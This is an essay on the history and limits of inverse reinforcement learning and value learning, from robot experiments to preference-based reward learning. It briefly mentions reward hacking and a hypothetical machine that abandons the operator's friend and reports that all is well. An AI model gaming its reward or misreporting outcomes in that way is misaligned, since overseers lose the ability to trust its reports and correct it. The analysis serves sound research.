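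An existing method called "knows what it knows" learning keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and acts only when they all imply the same choice. In the toll-road example, the driver paid 3 to save 4 minutes, so the weight on tolls, b, is less than 4/3 of the weight on minutes, a. If the next toll of 3 saves 5 minutes, every remaining hypothesis implies paying, so the learner pays. If it saves only 2 minutes, some hypotheses imply paying and others do not, so the learner asks the driver. Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. If the driver really chose the toll road for its lighting, and no hypothesis includes lighting, the learner may never ask.

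### The robot that poured almonds

After the helicopter experiments, the MIRI researchers cited a newer result. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to put a plate gently into a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. They had first tried a hand-written cost function for the plate task, but it produced fast, aggressive movements that cracked one of the plates.

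They started from the taxi researchers' assumption that a person is exponentially less likely to choose a movement the more it costs. To fit such a model, a program has to add up the weights of all the alternatives. The taxi program could do this because it had a road map. A robot arm can move in endlessly many ways, and nobody gave the program a model of what happens when a plate touches a rack. Finn and her colleagues therefore estimated the sum from the robot's own attempts:

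1. The robot tries the task several times with its current policy.
2. The program adjusts the cost function to make the demonstrations cheaper relative to all the attempts so far.
3. The program improves the policy under the new costs, and the robot tries again.

The cost function was a neural network, and the researchers designed no features for it, though they did supply some structure. In the plate task, the network received the gripper's position and speed relative to the target. In the almond task, the cup's location had to be inferred from visual features that another network had learned from camera images. The researchers also built in a preference for costs that fall steadily during a demonstration, which suits tasks that end at a target.

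People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. The robot then placed the plate successfully every time, while with an earlier IRL method it never did. It poured the almonds successfully 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent with the earlier method.

Finn and colleagues also tested whether the learned costs would work for a new target position, which few earlier robot projects had tested so directly. With the plate, the robot again succeeded 100 per cent of the time. With the almonds, success fell to 34 per cent when the robot learned a new policy from the old costs. The 84.7 per cent figure came from letting the program keep adjusting the costs while the robot practised with the cup in its new place. The researchers concluded that, on complex tasks, the costs explained the demonstrations only locally. They noted that a robot could still learn such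 tasks "simply by retaining the learned policy, and discarding the cost function".

That is a sensible way to get almonds into a cup, but it discards the cost function, which in value learning is supposed to record what the person wants. Taylor and colleagues summarize the work as "producing good results in robotic control tasks with complicated objectives". This summary is accurate about the robot's pouring but omits that the learned cost function often failed when somebody moved the cup.

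### Helicopters as a hazard

Most of the examples in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* involve an imaginary robot that cleans offices. A learning robot has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. The cleaning robot can usefully try different ways to mop, but it shouldn't try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues also discuss real machines, writing that "robot helicopters may run into the ground or damage property".

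"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treats a robot helicopter as an easy case because its programmers know the main danger in advance and can write a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. The paper expresses doubt that anybody could write such a rule for every possible disaster on a power grid or in a search-and-rescue operation.

One of their suggestions is to learn from demonstrations. Recordings of near-optimal behaviour might remove the need to explore, or at least provide a safe starting policy from which the learner departs only slightly. In support, they cite a 2005 paper by Abbeel and Ng on how a teacher's demonstrations reduce the need to explore, and guided cost learning as recent progress.

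The robot experiments are better evidence for this use than for value learning, because a demonstration can keep a machine away from dangerous states even if nobody works out what the demonstrator wanted. The helicopter team relied on this when they used pilots' flights to build a dynamics model before a controller took over. But demonstrations didn't remove the risk. The team still needed a safety pilot, and the PR2 needed 75 to 130 samples on top of its demonstrations.

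Amodei and colleagues also mention IRL as a possible defence against reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. They suggest first learning the reward function from recordings, then fixing it so that the system can't influence it later. Here they cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper and, again, guided cost learning. They acknowledge that a fixed reward function can't learn anything more, which might create other weaknesses. In the pouring experiment, fixing the costs and reusing them reduced success to 34 per cent, which gives an idea of how serious this could be.

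"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was also cautious about the newer, game-based version of IRL. It said the method might one day help a machine avoid harmful side effects, but that "we are still a long way away from practical systems" with a rich enough model to do so.

### Two flaws in learning by watching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in a simple plan for value alignment, in which a robot watches people, infers their reward function by IRL, and then acts on it.

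The first problem is that the robot would adopt the person's reward function, so a robot that watched somebody make coffee would want coffee too. Russell had already ruled this out in his answer on Edge. The fix is to give the robot one permanent goal, maximizing the person's reward, and have it treat the person's behaviour as information about that reward.

The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that people do a task efficiently, as if no one were learning from them, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and say what to do if the pot has been left on the hot plate. Standard IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching, or for a robot that asks what the button with the steam symbol does or makes an undrinkable cup while learning.

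The helicopter pilot who swept the controls back and forth had already acted more like a teacher than the standard theory allows, but he was teaching the program about the helicopter, not his goals.

### The cooperative game

To allow for teaching, the Berkeley researchers defined a game for a person and a robot. Both can act, both see the state of the world, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity, θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate rule requiring it.

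Finding the best pair of policies for two agents with private information is usually extremely hard. Here θ is the only private information, and the researchers proved that the problem reduces to planning for a single agent that can't see θ. They also proved that the robot needs to track only the current state and its current probabilities for θ.

In their example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. An efficient person makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92.

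A teacher would make one of each, which is worth 1. A robot that expects efficient behaviour takes this to mean that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 by not making two staples, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92θ. Teaching therefore gives the higher total when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

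In this example, the robot wrongly infers that θ is 0.5 but still takes the right action. The game rewards the robot for acting well, so knowing the person's exact preferences is useful only as far as it helps the robot do that.

When the robot has to act alone and can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as though the average of its possible reward functions were the true one. In the toll example, if a is 1 and the robot thinks b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, it would act as if b were 0.75. It would refuse to pay a toll of 3 to save 2 minutes, because 3 × 0.75 is more than 2. If b is really 0.5, refusing is a mistake.

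Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2004, 2006 and 2008 methods as ways for the robot to estimate θ. They say Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning find the reward functions consistent with optimal behaviour, then choose one by its margin. They describe the taxi researchers' model as IRL for a "noisily expert" person. They don't use the driving results to argue that these estimates are correct, and they cite no helicopter paper, although Abbeel, a co-author, had written some.

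### Teaching a simulated robot

The researchers tested teaching on a simulated grid. Each grid had either 3 or 10 reward features, which measured closeness to particular points, and both players knew where those points were. For the first half of the game, the person steered while the robot watched. For the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. It inferred the reward function with the taxi researchers' maximum entropy method.

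The "person" was also a program. In one condition it collected as much reward as it could, as IRL assumes an expert will. In the other it chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the path's feature totals, and φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect, on average, from somebody with the true θ. The first term is the reward the path collects. The second term penalizes paths whose totals differ from the expected ones, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be informative.

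On one map with two rewarding areas, the efficient program went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was but little else. The teaching program visited both areas, and the robot's inferred map was much closer to the true one.

Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, teaching beat efficient demonstration on all three measures. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. The other two compared the inferred and true reward functions more directly. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001) with both 3 and 10 features.

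The researchers also varied how efficient the robot expected the person to be. A robot learns nothing from a person's behaviour if it expects that behaviour to be random, and if it expects perfection, it can't distinguish the many reward functions that lead to the same best path. The robot lost the least reward when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's behaviour.

This is strong evidence that efficient behaviour can be a poor source of information about goals, even when the learner's features are correct. It is weaker evidence about learning from real people, because the simulated teacher knew the true reward function exactly and also knew how the robot would interpret its path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", but they expect experienced users to start teaching on their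 own and warn designers not to assume otherwise. They cite the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as an example of what can happen when designers make wrong assumptions about users.

### The walker and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues considered people who fail to act on their own preferences, such as somebody who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

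Evans and colleagues cite applications to recommender systems, spoken dialogue systems and the movements of herders in East Africa, and they also discuss the posts and advertisements that social networks show. They cite no robot research. In slides on the work, they mention driving as a skill people have but can't describe in numbers. Abbeel and Ng had used driving to make nearly the same point in 2004, but Evans and colleagues use it only as an example and don't refer to an experiment.

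Their model allows for two kinds of error besides random noise. The first is false belief, such as not knowing that a shop is closed. The second is a tendency to overvalue whatever is close, which they represent by dividing the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the tendency.

Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 10 and a donut at 6. When she sets out, the cafe is 6 steps away and a donut shop on the way is 4 steps away. The cafe scores 10/7, or about 1.4, and the donut scores 6/5, or 1.2, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut scores 6 and the cafe, now 2 steps away, scores 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in for the donut. Evans and his colleagues call a walker like Alice "naive", because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A "sophisticated" walker with the same preferences would foresee it and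 take a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and temptation, given the observed walks. In one test, a walker chose the donut chain twice and the cafe once. A model that allowed only for random noise inferred a preference for donuts. The fuller model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the cafe.

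The researchers then compared the program's explanations with those of people who saw the same walks:

- In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice and knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- In the second, 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program's three most plausible explanations were the same as theirs.
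- In the third, 50 people saw the three walks described above, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the cafe.

That last figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. Even so, many of these people clearly weren't just counting visits, which was the main thing the researchers needed to show.

The experiments test whether the program reasons about other people as an onlooker would, but not whether that reasoning is right, because the walker is a figure on a grid with no preferences to check. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than onlookers' opinions is a priority. The model also covers only the errors its designers put into it. If a driver misses a quicker turning out of habit, rather than because of a false belief or a temptation, the program would have to attribute the mistake to noise or to a dislike of the street.

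### What Russell told the public

Russell did more than anyone in these years to promote IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. He had easy access to the robot experiments because Abbeel worked with him at Berkeley, but his talks and interviews from the period rely on imaginary robots, written records and theorems instead.

In Quanta Magazine's April 2015 interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Stuart Russell again uses the coffee example to explain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). He points to books, films and the web as records of what people value, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". The real learning system he discusses is a program that taught itself to play Atari games from the screen and the score, which he uses to explain ordinary reinforcement learning, where the goal is given.

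In his slides for a MIRI event, *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell came closest to citing a result. He wrote that the "algorithms and theorems" for IRL were "already in place", and his example was the simulated map from the cooperative game. In January 2017, in *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), he named Abbeel as one of his collaborators but repeated two of his earlier reasons for optimism, the record of human behaviour and the economic incentives. He suggested a personal assistant and a smart home as practical projects, which implies that he thought the practical work was still to be done.

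The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, provided funding for the work on the cooperative game, the study of inconsistent walkers and one author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It too used the coffee example when it explained Russell's project to the public.

Other writers took up Russell's proposal without citing robot experiments. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites Ng and Russell (2000) and Russell's 2015 work to introduce IRL, then objects that nobody has yet defined the values a machine is supposed to learn. His example is American landowners, who traditionally owned the air above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A machine that had learned that landowners claimed this air, but not why, could not have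 judged whether they would mind losing it.

In an essay that the AI Alignment Forum later republished, Steinhardt and Evans object more directly to the claim that books and films could serve as data. They credit Russell as the main advocate of IRL for learning human values and consider the approach promising, but they point out that IRL programs normally receive a list of states and actions, along with a dynamics model. These are reasonable to expect when an expert is parking a car, because sensors can record the steering and braking and a simulator can supply the dynamics, but a history book or an online video provides neither.

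They imagine a video of two pilots flying a plane, in which someone attacks one pilot and he hits back by reflex. Before a program can infer anything about his values, somebody has to decide whether a reflex counts as an action. The program can't learn the answer from the video, because the video doesn't show what went on in the pilot's mind.

Steinhardt and Evans also explain why accurate prediction would not show that a program has learned a person's values. Someone might do a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will be right 99 per cent of the time, and could easily score higher than one that has the goal right but makes a few small errors elsewhere. The best two methods in the taxi study were only about one percentage point apart, which is too close to tell which one had the drivers' reasons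 right.

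## What the safety texts left out, and whether the inference holds

Robot experiments bear on human values only by way of an argument, and none of the safety texts from 2011 to 2017 spelled it out. A reader could still have pieced it together from the reports of success:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) worked on hard physical tasks.
2. It worked by recovering what the expert wanted.
3. It can recover human values in the same way.

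The first premise is true, although the helicopter experiments are a weak example of it. The second is false for the helicopter experiments and mostly untested elsewhere. The third needs separate support, because people going about their lives differ from a pilot flying loops in ways that matter a great deal to the mathematics.

### What the successes showed

The off-road robot Crusher, the model of Pittsburgh's taxi drivers and the robot arm that put plates in a rack all support the first premise, because in each case an algorithm fitted a reward function to demonstrations and the result worked. The helicopters performed the most spectacular tasks, but engineers set their reward weights.

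The helicopter team's summaries made this easy to miss. In the abstract of their 2007 paper, Abbeel and colleagues write that a pilot flew the helicopter to help them find a reward function, and in the conclusion they write that they used apprenticeship learning algorithms to determine it. They explain only in the middle of the paper that they set aside the algorithm's weights and chose their own. They are clearer in their 2010 paper, which Taylor and colleagues later cited as a success for IRL. They write there that they learned a "trajectory-based task specification", and they list IRL as related work that extracts a reward function instead.

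In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also give the algorithms too much credit. They cite the 2007 helicopter as a success for methods that use a rule of thumb to choose among the many reward functions that fit any one set of demonstrations, but people made that choice for the helicopter. They also warn, in the same sentence as the helicopter citation, that failing to identify the reward raises fundamental problems for how well, and how safely, an agent will perform other tasks.

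That warning applies to the second premise, because the 2010 team found that many reward functions worked. Suppose that weights matching the pilot's preferences produce a good flight 95 per cent of the time, that other workable weights do so 90 per cent of the time, and that both kinds are equally likely at first. One good flight then raises the probability that the weights match from 50 to 51 per cent.

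Changing the task is a more informative test, because a wrong reward function is more likely to fail on a new task. Few of the robot projects included such a test, and the results were mixed. The robot arm's learned cost functions still worked when the researchers moved the plate's target, but usually failed when they moved the cup. Crusher drove well on new terrain.

### Which limits reached the safety papers

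The robotics researchers stated most of the limits of their work. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, for instance, says that it assumes an expert who can already perform the manoeuvres. The table shows how the three safety papers from 2016 that cited robot research treat six such limits. "Repeated" means that the safety paper states the same limit or lists it as a condition of its own work. "Replaced" means that it gives a different warning about a related problem.

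| Limit of the robot experiments | Taylor and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supplied the features | Replaced: a classifier needs the right variables | Replaced: a goal that covers one thing ignores the rest | Repeated, as a condition of their test |
| Dynamics known or learned separately | Absent | Replaced: a system may act on wrong beliefs | Repeated, as a condition of their game |
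| Demonstrators were near-experts | Repeated | Repeated | Replaced: an efficient expert may teach badly |
| Tasks were narrow | Repeated | Repeated, for exploration | Absent |
| Reward not identified | Replaced: learned goals may only resemble the real ones | Absent | Repeated |
| Success measured by performance | Absent | Replaced: a high score can hide a failure | Absent, though their test compared rewards directly |

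Every limit except the last appears in at least one of the three papers, and the last matters most for the second premise. Taylor and colleagues report "human-level performance" without adding that the helicopter team measured only performance. They also write that the taxi researchers' method turned IRL into a "well-posed optimization problem". This describes the mathematics fairly, but a well-posed problem can still leave the trade-offs undetermined. In the toll example, different weights on time and money predicted exactly the same choices.

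It would be unreasonable to expect much more. The survey covers eight research areas and gives the helicopters only part of one sentence, which could not include all six limits. A warning that people are unreliable demonstrators follows immediately. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has one paragraph on the subject and mentions the assumption that people are nearly rational. Still, a few more words, such as "with hand-chosen reward weights", would have stopped readers from drawing the second premise from the helicopters.

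Several safety texts also contain warnings that the robotics papers lack, such as warnings about immoral demonstrators or machines that mislead their operators. Amodei and colleagues add that a robot may carry out its task perfectly and still break something that nobody thought to mention. The safety writers were mostly worried about different problems from the robotics researchers, and were not simply repeating good results with the caveats removed.

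### Whether more tasks would settle the reward

The simplest defence of the third premise is that one task reveals too little, but a machine could learn a person's values by watching them do many different tasks. Amin and colleagues worked out how far this is true.

They split a person's reward into two parts. The agent knows the part that belongs to the task. It has to learn the other part, which stays the same from task to task and covers things like health, money and moral principles. A car rewarded for parallel parking might park neatly but box in its neighbours, because only the constant part of the reward takes them into account.

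Suppose first that the agent can choose the tasks. It puts the person in some state and offers two options: stay there, or move to a reference state worth 0. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. Say the state's true value is between −1 and 1. If the person stays when there is no bonus, the value is at least 0. If the person then leaves when staying carries a penalty of 0.5, the value is at most 0.5. Each choice halves the range, so seven demonstrations locate the value to within 0.01. A demonstration here shows what the person would do in every state, so the same seven demonstrations cover all the states. In general, the number needed for an accuracy of ε grows only as log(1/ε).

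The researcher can solve the toll problem by raising or lowering the toll until the driver switches roads. The toll at which the driver switches shows how the driver trades time against money.

This method requires that the agent be free to set any task with any reward. A researcher could easily vary a toll, but to find out how much a driver cares about pedestrians, they would have to raise the reward for endangering one until the driver accepted. It would often be unethical to test the values that matter most for safety this way.

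Amin and colleagues therefore also considered tasks that arrive from outside, perhaps in the worst possible order. The agent proposes a policy for each task and the person inspects it. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy. The agent works as follows:

1. Keep a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that contains every reward function still possible.
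2. For each new task, propose the policy that is best for the reward function at the region's centre.
3. After a mistake, discard the half of the region that the demonstration rules out, fit the smallest stretched ball around what remains, and carry on.

The region shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with every mistake, and it can never shrink to nothing because the true reward function stays inside it. The number of mistakes therefore has a ceiling. With d unknown quantities it is at most

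2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε).

With a tolerance of 0.1, that comes to 48 mistakes for two unknown weights and about 1,065 for ten. Amin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm's worst-case number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d, the number of weights. Their upper bound grows faster, roughly with the square of d, so a better algorithm may exist.

The limit on mistakes holds however many tasks arrive, which is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that the agent learns the reward function. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, but it also learns nothing more. The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not their timing, so an agent may complete a thousand tasks without a mistake and still get the next one wrong. The agent is sure to have the reward function approximately right only once its behavior could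 not surprise the person on any possible task, and it cannot bring that about by itself.

The result is also hard to apply to safety because Amin and colleagues count a mistake only when the person notices it. They say a shortfall nobody notices arguably shouldn't count. That is reasonable for coffee and parking, but it fits badly with the case Soares imagined, in which a machine abandons the operator's friend and reports that all is well.

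### Mistakes that look like preferences

Both results also require the person to demonstrate the best possible behaviour. A helicopter pilot sometimes comes close to that, but most people don't in most of what they do.

Steinhardt and Evans describe how a program can infer the wrong preferences when it misjudges what a person could do, what they knew, or what they were planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the program infers that they want to reset it over and over.

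They simulated one such error. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly with each day's delay. Someone who chose perfectly would do the work on the first day or not at all. The simulated person waits until the last day, as people do. One program inferred the person's preferences by assuming that people choose well, apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally did the work, the program attributed all nine days of behavior to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second program, which allowed for the possibility that people overvalue the present, never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

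So six days of evidence made the first program more certain of a false conclusion. This is worse than the toll example, where extra data of the same kind merely failed to help.

Better data would help with some of this. Watching one person for years would reveal many long-term plans, but most records are snapshots of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare the problem to opinion polls. A 2-point rise in a candidate's support after a speech could mean that 2 per cent of people changed their minds, or that 6 per cent moved towards the candidate and 4 per cent moved away. They also consider the reply that a program with a person's goals right should eventually predict the details of behaviour better than other programs. They think this is reasonable but not safe to rely on. For example, linguists believe that sentences have a tree structure, yet the programs that best predicted the next word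 at the time mostly treated a sentence as a chain.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even with perfect data, a program with no fixed assumption about people's errors could not work out both the errors and the values. They assume that the program already knows everything a person would do in every situation. The program then tries to divide this behaviour into a reward function and what they call a "planner", which turns the person's wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

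The trouble is that any reward function will fit if the planner is strange enough. Take the driver who pays the toll. Besides the sensible explanation, that the driver wants to save time and is fairly good at it, they construct three others:

- The driver wants nothing, and has a planner that would produce exactly this behaviour whatever the driver wanted.
- The driver gets a reward of 1 for each action that the driver in fact takes and 0 for any other, and always takes the most rewarding action available. This driver pays the toll for the love of paying it.
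- The driver gets a penalty of 1 for each of those same actions, and always takes the worst one available.

A fourth explanation reverses both halves of the sensible one. This driver wants to waste time and money, but is exactly as bad at wasting them as the sensible driver is good at saving them.

All of these predict the same choices on every road and at every toll, so varying the tasks cannot distinguish them. Amin and colleagues' binary search works only because they assume that the person chooses well. A wrong guess could also lead to a large loss. If a program can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss.

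Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation down, and they argue that it doesn't help here:

1. Feeding the reward function into the planner produces the person's behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
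2. Each of the three strange explanations consists of a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. The sensible explanation also has to record how, when and by how much people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need thousands of such details, so it is probably longer.
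4. The reversed explanation differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so the two are about equally long.

The first, second and fourth steps are close to proofs, though they depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation had the shortest code. The third step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They support it with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, both across and within cultures, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument. But the fourth step alone is enough to show that the razor fails, because a method that cannot tell a person's values from their exact opposite isn't much use, even if it rejects the other three explanations.

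Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had made the point less formally in a 2015 essay. He argued that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, nobody knew how to work out what that person wanted.

The theorem applies to helicopter pilots too. In principle, Garett Oku might have hated loops and been very bad at avoiding them. Nobody considered this, because everyone involved already knew that he was an expert who was trying to fly well. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a "normative assumption", a belief about what people want or how sensibly they act that observation alone can't supply. The helicopter and driving researchers already had a good one. Their results show how well IRL can work when somebody already knows that the demonstrator is good at the task, but not what to assume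 about everybody else.

### What extra assumptions can buy

Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the problem hopeless. People judge each other's wants and failings every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. There are many possible positions between assuming that people choose well and assuming nothing.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and two colleagues, including Pieter Abbeel of the helicopter team, had a neural network learn how a demonstrator plans. They tried two versions, both of which assumed that a demonstrator makes the same kinds of error in similar tasks. The first version was given the demonstrator's reward function in 7,000 tasks before it inferred the reward in another 1,000. The second had no known rewards, so it first learned to plan almost perfectly and then adjusted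 itself to fit the demonstrations.

The demonstrators were six kinds of program that moved around small mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One was perfect, two gave way to temptation or took detours to avoid it, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was too cautious. Each kind came with and without added randomness. The researchers scored each method by planning with the rewards it had inferred and counting how much true reward the plan collected.

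The network collected more reward when it learned the demonstrators' errors than when it was trained to assume the wrong ones. Averaged over the 12 demonstrators, it collected 67 per cent of the possible reward when the researchers trained it to assume a perfect demonstrator, and 80 per cent when they trained it to assume random noise. Of the versions that learned the errors, the one with known rewards collected 90 per cent, and variants of the one without them collected 85 or 86 per cent.

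But the network was only an approximate planner, which lowered its score. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planner that assumed so collected 98 per cent, against about 87 for the versions that learned. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning people's biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning biases than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner averaged 96 per cent over the six demonstrators without randomness, compared with 87 for the version with known rewards. Over the six with randomness, the exact planner averaged 48 per cent and the version with known rewards averaged 92.

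The most striking figures are in an appendix. The researchers also checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next move after they had rearranged the walls. These are the results for the perfect demonstrator:

| Method | Share of possible reward collected | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that began by planning almost perfectly | 88.5% | 63.6% |
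| Network with some known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network with neither kind of help | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted behaviour best was nearly useless for finding out what the demonstrator wanted, while the least accurate predictor did this best. Part of the explanation is harmless, since several moves are often equally good and a program can identify the goal perfectly but still predict the wrong move. The last row is worrying because the network had found a combination of planner and reward that reproduced behaviour well, even in new mazes, with an almost worthless reward function. This outcome is to be expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It is also a reason for caution about the taxi model, which the researchers judged entirely by its predictions.

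The researchers ran all of these experiments in simulation and wrote the demonstrators' true rewards themselves. Shah and colleagues call that a core limitation. They also doubt that real people make the same errors across different kinds of task, although both versions of their method depend on this.

More recent work drops the assumption that people are already good at what they do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues including Stuart Russell, considers somebody who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. What an observer can infer from the viewer's choices alone depends on how the viewer learns.

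Suppose the observer knows only that the viewer improves, so that the average amount lost per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the viewer's favourite by recommending whatever the viewer chose last time. In total, these recommendations lose at most slightly more than the viewer's own choices do.

However, the observer can only be guaranteed to learn the favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a viewer who always picks thrillers. The choices would be the same whether the viewer likes nothing else or likes everything equally, so any guess will be badly wrong in one of these cases, however long the observer watches. The driver who always takes the toll road poses the same problem.

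The second kind of viewer makes informative mistakes, picking better-liked films more often but not always, according to the formula from the taxi model. The viewer bases these choices on estimates of enjoyment that grow more accurate with time. The observer can recover the whole set of preferences by counting this viewer's choices. If the viewer ends up choosing thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 and romances 10, then the viewer prefers thrillers to comedies by log(60/30), or 0.69, and comedies to romances by log(30/10), or 1.10, in units set by how consistent the viewer is. The early, ill-informed choices distort the counts, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error falls towards zero, for both single choices and sequences of choices. They leave open, among other questions, whether the observer's recommendations to this kind of viewer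 are also guaranteed to be nearly the best.

This is a real reply to the objection that people are not experts, but it replaces one strong assumption with another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that people with limited minds don't follow the formula exactly, since that would require perfect estimates of how good each option is. Their error bound also gets worse as the rarest choice gets rarer, because an observer learns little about an option that people rarely take. This hardly matters for films, but it matters a good deal for a machine that has to know how bad it would be to do something no decent person does.

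### Asking for less than values

Another reply is to defend only part of the conclusion. Christiano distinguished two meanings of "learning what someone wants." In ambitious value learning, a machine learns what a person wants in the long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. In narrow value learning, it learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing at the moment, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

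The robot experiments are decent evidence for narrow value learning. Researchers taught machines to pursue goals such as putting a plate in a rack, parking a car and getting across town without first working out the demonstrators' broader values. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, since the person parking the car could in theory be trying to hit the wall and failing. But the assumption that rules this out, that people are fairly good at what they are doing, is far safer for parking than for choosing a career or a government. Errors are also easier to see, since a passenger can tell whether the car is in the space.

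Narrow goals can stop making sense when circumstances change. Someone saving dollars would stop wanting them if shops stopped accepting them, but a machine that had learned only to save dollars might keep saving them. Sotala's example of the landowners and the air above their fields illustrates the same problem. To know when a goal no longer applies, a machine must either know what the goal was for, which leads back towards the ambitious problem, or keep checking with the person.

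Checking a machine's behavior works as long as the person can follow what the machine is doing. The writers who recommended IRL for safety were mostly thinking of machines that would surpass their operators, and it is least certain that a person could follow those. The helicopter team didn't have this problem, because the researchers decided which maneuvers the helicopter should fly and a safety pilot stood in the field with his finger on the switch.

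## How the citations changed once people compared behaviours, 2017 to 2026

Almost anyone can watch two aerobatic loops and pick the better one, even though few people can fly one. In June 2017, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a machine from such judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how they showed people pairs of short clips, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. Safety papers continued to cite inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) afterwards, but some of the most prominent now took their examples of success from video games and simulated robots.

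### Two clips and a choice

The program trains two neural networks side by side. One is the policy. The other is a reward model, a predictor of human judgements that takes the place of a hand-written reward function. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, badly at first.
2. The program takes two clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the recordings and shows them to a person.
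3. The person chooses the better clip or calls them equal. If the person can't compare them, the program drops the pair.
4. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, which produces new behaviour to judge.

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The program adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and assumes that

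P(person prefers the first clip) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

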